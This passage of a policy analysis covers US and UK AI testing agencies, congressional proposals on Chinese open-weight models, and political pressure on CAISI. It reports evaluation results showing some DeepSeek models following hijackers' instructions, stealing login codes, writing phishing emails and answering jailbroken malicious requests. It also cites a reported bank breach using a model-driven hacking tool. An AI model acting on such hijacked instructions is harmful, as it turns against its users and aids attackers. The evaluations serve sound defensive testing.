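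In their foreword, the chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a useful warning about the cost of switching. But a business that downloads a model can keep running it without the developer's permission, so it depends less on the supplier than a customer who needs spare parts or an online service. The business would still depend on China for better versions.

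The chairmen also cite public reports that someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, this is more direct evidence of misuse than anything the committees found at the American companies. But a single case of misuse doesn't by itself show that the model's release added risk.

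### Recommendations and what followed

The committees made 12 recommendations. They want to prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. They also propose an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and components in a product, so that customers can tell whether it contains a Chinese model under another name. CISA would coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and an independent board would investigate serious ones.

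These measures could reduce dependence and protect government data, but they would do little about criminals, who can download the same weights whatever the government buys. The incident reports and shared intelligence would be more useful against misuse. The proposal to improve the government's ability to assess foreign models would also be more useful, especially if testers could examine the models before publication.

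The committees also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models. Developers would get public computing power, shared test facilities and legal access to advanced American models for training, which would in effect let American companies distil those models lawfully. Federal agencies would provide customers. Uren strongly supports the idea and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to object to training on their models' outputs. Better American open-weight models could also help attackers, so the programme would need to test them before release.

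The report has affected at least one company's plans. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, had completed its purchase of Cursor in August, so Anysphere may also have commercial reasons to switch. Congress has not enacted the report's recommendations.

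### Divisions within the US government

The committees' approach partly fits the administration's policy. Officials have promoted American open models, accused Chinese developers of misconduct and left open-weight models out of the voluntary safety tests.

| Date in 2026 | Official or body | Position or action |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones |
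| Late July | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Accused Moonshot of distilling American models and illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips |
| 4 August | White House officials | Told companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the tests |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Published the advisory on distillation |
| October | Department of Homeland Security | Its order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian systems became public |
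| 20 November | House committee chairmen | Called for wider bans in government and support for American open models |

These positions partly reflect different jobs. An agency that protects federal networks has good reason to avoid software it doesn't trust, while an official responsible for economic policy may worry more about American companies losing customers. But Bessent's call for equal standards is hard to reconcile with an exemption for Chinese models two weeks later. The Straits Times reports that he has also proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the one for American stockbrokers, that would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. The companies might contribute technical knowledge, but they would also influence the tests they have to pass.

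Some members of Congress want compulsory review. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models in July. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological risks, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but could deploy if the government missed its deadline.

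If the bill covered open-weight models, even the shorter period would be about twice as long as Chinese developers have recently held back their weights, and would allow time to retrain a model for harm. The deadline would also prevent an understaffed agency from blocking a release indefinitely, though a dangerous model could be released before the NSA finished assessing it.

Gottheimer is also sponsoring a bipartisan bill, with the Republican Nick LaLota, to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Garbarino and Moolenaar will therefore lose their chairmanships in January, and others will decide what to do with their recommendations.

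### What evidence could settle

Researchers could settle part of the argument between Amodei and the letter's signatories by giving attackers and defenders the same model and measuring how quickly each group benefits. The answer probably varies by field. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but there may be no comparably quick defence against a new virus. Evidence that open models help network defenders therefore wouldn't show that publishing a model with advanced biological abilities is safe.

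The importance of distillation can also be tested. If it is the core of Chinese AI development, as the three security agencies believe, Chinese models should fall further behind when American companies get better at blocking it. A longer lag would not by itself prove the agencies right, because chip restrictions could also cause one. But if the lag stayed the same despite effective blocking, the agencies' claim would look exaggerated.

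Tests can't settle how much irreversible risk a country should accept in return for cheaper models, more competition and less power for a few companies, or who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. Amodei's proposal would require developers of the most capable models to wait for test results. The approach in the July letter would delay restrictions until there is evidence of harm, and the people exposed to an attack would bear more of the risk in the meantime.

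## Expertise and institutional pressure inside the agencies

The officials who supply evidence for these disputes work in small agencies, under politicians who often already favour an answer. The work requires an unusual mix of skills. Machine learning engineers have to run a very large model correctly and tell whether a poor result comes from a weak model or a bad set-up. People with hacking experience have to judge what success on a simulated network would mean on a real one, and only a biologist or chemist can tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. Intelligence analysts know which groups might want such help, and economists can estimate how many people use a model and what it costs compared with the alternatives.

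NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) advised the federal government to maintain and strengthen its expertise in technical, legal, social science and policy fields. NTIA wanted officials to be able to interpret evidence as well as collect it.

### Staff, money and outside help

CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But hiring such people is difficult. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that these specialists could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join the government for "tours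 of duty". This would bring in up-to-date knowledge, though some would be testing the products of past or future employers.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in the two years before; about $15 million with a government loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |

AISI's funding is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, and about eight times according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's ratio is probably lower because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan as part of CAISI's funding for the year.

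CAISI's budget limits the tests it can run. OpenAI's study of how dangerous gpt-oss could become assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. Spending $1 million on computing to test one model would take a tenth of CAISI's regular annual funding. In June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

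Both the American and British institutes fill gaps with outside help. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The June 2026 executive order assigned classified tests of hacking ability to other officials, including the head of the NSA. Universities supplied much of the material for CAISI's cyber tests, and NIST lists a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined.

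NIST also runs a consortium that had grown to about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of its six new task groups covers chemical and biological security. The consortium's usefulness is hard to judge because NIST has not published records of its meetings or achievements.

### The DualChem benchmark

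Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has worked with CAISI under a research agreement since February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes their first joint product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on molecular design, synthesis and the handling of information. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

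Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesise a protein, so it is a useful complement to refusal tests like CAISI's for GLM-5.2.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

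DualChem can't replace an uplift trial because no novices take part, though Scale presents it as a way to study how much a model helps a novice. It does grade whether answers are correct, which CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said officials had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said the company could repeat the work in any field the government cared about, which would bring in useful expertise but also benefit Scale commercially.

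### From safety to security and competition

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute after the international AI Safety Summit of 2023. In 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

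The statement gave CAISI six duties:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess American and foreign adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
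- look for security flaws, hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- work with other federal agencies on tests;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

The last duty makes CAISI an advocate for American companies as well as a tester of their models. The duty to assess competition is less clearly promotional, since a government may need to know how much it depends on foreign technology. But that duty means CAISI will study foreign models' popularity and capabilities even when they pose no particular danger.

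CAISI's name changed again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump issued an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The center's duties on NIST's current page are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". A House Science Committee bill (2026) would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

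Priorities at the AI Safety Institute had begun to change before its 2025 renaming. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report that managers told staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in AI and encouraged them to work on tools that would strengthen America's position in the world.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and similarly renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's stated purpose, to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, does not include promoting British companies.

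AISI is not independent of the government. Transformer reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as AISI's interim director. These links help AISI influence policy and get access to classified expertise, but they also bring its leaders close to the politicians and intelligence officials who use its findings.

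### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is the best public example of how its two roles mix. Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The DeepSeek evaluation, released on 30 September 2025, was CAISI's first large one. NIST summarised it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. The table combines NIST's figures with those in Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

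| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges solved) | V3.1: 40% | GPT-5: 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming problems solved) | V3.1: 55% | 63–67% |
| Responded to openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Tried to steal login codes when an attacker tried to hijack it | R1: 37% | 4% |
| Produced phishing emails when an attacker tried to hijack it | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: 0% |
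| Repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | V3.1: 5% in English, 12% in Chinese | 2–3% |

NIST reported that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. On the OpenRouter marketplace, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison.

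Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that reliance on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more cautious in its own text. MeriTalk quotes its warning that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also acknowledged that its measurements had limitations.

### What the DeepSeek tests support

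The tests give good evidence that these DeepSeek models were easier to hijack and jailbreak than the American ones. Differences such as 94% against 8% are too large to blame on small choices in the set-up. The hijacking results matter most to businesses that let an agent read email or run programs. The jailbreak result is less useful for judging the risk from criminals, who can remove refusals anyway.

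Neither result supports a warning about foreign AI in general, because CAISI tested models from only one Chinese company. CAISI's later assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published by NIST, found that the model resisted hijacking much better.

The cost result is also narrower than NIST's heading, which stated that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones. CAISI compared V3.1's cost only with that of GPT-5-mini, a small American model of similar ability, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 or Opus 4 was cheaper. MeriTalk then misreported the figure, saying that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54% more (1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

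NIST's headline finding on censorship was that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. For V3.1, the difference was about twofold in English and at least fourfold in Chinese. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the answers came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. These results can help a school or news service choose a model, but they aren't evidence of the kind of danger that NTIA considered when it asked whether to restrict open weights.

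Growth in downloads measures competition, not danger, although it does affect how many people a security weakness could harm. The percentage exaggerates the change because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the count started before most people had heard of the company.

The sharpest criticism came from Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with fewer restrictions. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation a political "hit piece" and accused NIST of confusing the use of DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with running the weights on one's own computer, which doesn't. He added that CAISI had shown no backdoor or spying mechanism in the weights.

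Hartford is right that running the model locally avoids sending prompts to DeepSeek, and a company that reads only the national security warnings might miss that. But CAISI's hijacking results also apply to local use, and watching an idle model for network traffic, as Hartford suggests, would not detect its vulnerability to hijacking.

He also objects, correctly, that nobody can reproduce the private benchmarks, although CAISI used public ones too. His claim that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models is wrong, since gpt-oss was among the four American models. A stronger objection is that CAISI tested for Chinese political bias without testing American models for American bias. CAISI did this because its duty is to look for foreign influence, but the results therefore can't be used to rank the models by overall political neutrality.

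Supporters quickly used the findings politically. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the findings would increase support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said they confirmed earlier warnings and called the models "Huawei on steroids". The hijacking results support caution about using these DeepSeek models on government systems. The Huawei comparison concerns dependence on a Chinese supplier, which CAISI's security tests did not measure.

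### Who controls the results

In June 2026, administration officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out Trump's new order. CAISI kept testing models internally. According to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the White House had also made CAISI remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

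Republican senator Ted Budd criticized the halt in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that public findings helped researchers and businesses, citing CAISI's work on DeepSeek. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

The halt in publishing was either temporary or selective. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out between July and September, but AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. All three assessments covered Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons, so CAISI may still have stopped publishing research on the safety of American models.

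Selective publication can mislead people even if every number is right. If CAISI found the same weakness in a Chinese model and an American one but could publish only the Chinese result, businesses might switch to a model that was no safer.

In April 2026, the White House also intervened in CAISI's leadership by removing the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

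In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

Some people AP interviewed thought this might bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Kratsios and Cairncross have both promoted American open-weight models, so they would have a political interest in the test results of any such model.

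None of these accounts describes an official changing a test score. Several results also went against the administration's message. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than an American model on most of the benchmarks it compared. AISI, which answers to a different government, independently reached a view of GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to CAISI's.

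There is much better evidence that politics affected what CAISI studied and what officials emphasised. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine Chinese models, and CAISI measured their repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives and their adoption as well as their security. It did so again for Kimi K2 Thinking, which matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST. Lutnick used qualified findings about one company to make a statement about American dominance. China's ministries also combine security with promoting Chinese industry.

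CAISI can also produce sound findings that officials ignore. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026. The results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders.

### Access and speed

Both institutes need developers' permission to test closed models before release, so they have a reason not to anger those developers. The developers also have reasons to support the institutes. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to get more money and responsibilities, perhaps because it would rather deal with a technical agency it knew than with security officials who might delay its releases.

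This dependence hasn't kept AISI from finding faults. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The lists may be incomplete because the companies decide what to include, but they show that AISI can report problems without losing access.

Agencies depend less on developers for access when they assess open-weight models. CAISI could criticise DeepSeek without worrying that the company would cut off its access, whereas it might lose early access to OpenAI's next model if it criticised that company harshly in public. This could make official reports harsher on open-weight developers than on closed ones, though there is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a finding for this reason.

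Agencies also face a tradeoff between speed and thoroughness. CAISI published its 19-benchmark evaluation of DeepSeek the month after V3.1 came out, but by then R1 was eight months old. UK AISI and CAISI produced their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 much faster, but it gave results from only two tests. Early findings are more useful to defenders, but politicians and journalists may keep quoting a preliminary figure long after the agencies would have revised it.

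### A secret framework

The secrecy of the administration's voluntary testing framework makes it hard for outsiders to judge any of this. Semafor compares it with approving medicines or testing cars by secret methods, which would do little for public confidence. The same commentary partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the science of AI safety is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a working system. The framework mainly lets officials learn about models' new abilities early, and they have good reason to keep what they learn about hacking private.

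That defence justifies withholding test questions and descriptions of working attacks. But officials would not give away any exploit by revealing who chose the threshold, how many models they tested and why they exempted open-weight models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public.

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office later refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders can't tell whether the exemption is based on a technical assessment or on concerns about competition.

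### The demand for a single number

Politicians also want to know how far ahead of China the United States is. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead allows, which makes the size of the lead seem decisive. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. In May 2026, NIST published CAISI's estimate that the lead was about eight months. That figure is easy to quote, but estimates vary with the test and the model.

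People can use the same figure to argue for opposite policies. Someone who wants more safety testing could say eight months is enough time to slow down, while someone who fears China could say the margin is too small to risk. Qian thinks the second reaction is common because people also worry about China's electricity, data and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and a shortage of advanced chips limits what AI companies can do with the rest. Judging such claims takes economists and energy specialists, because hacking tests don't cover these subjects.

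A national lead is also a poor guide to the risk from open weights. If an American company published a model as capable as the best closed one, defenders would have no time left to prepare, even though the United States would be just as far ahead of China as before.
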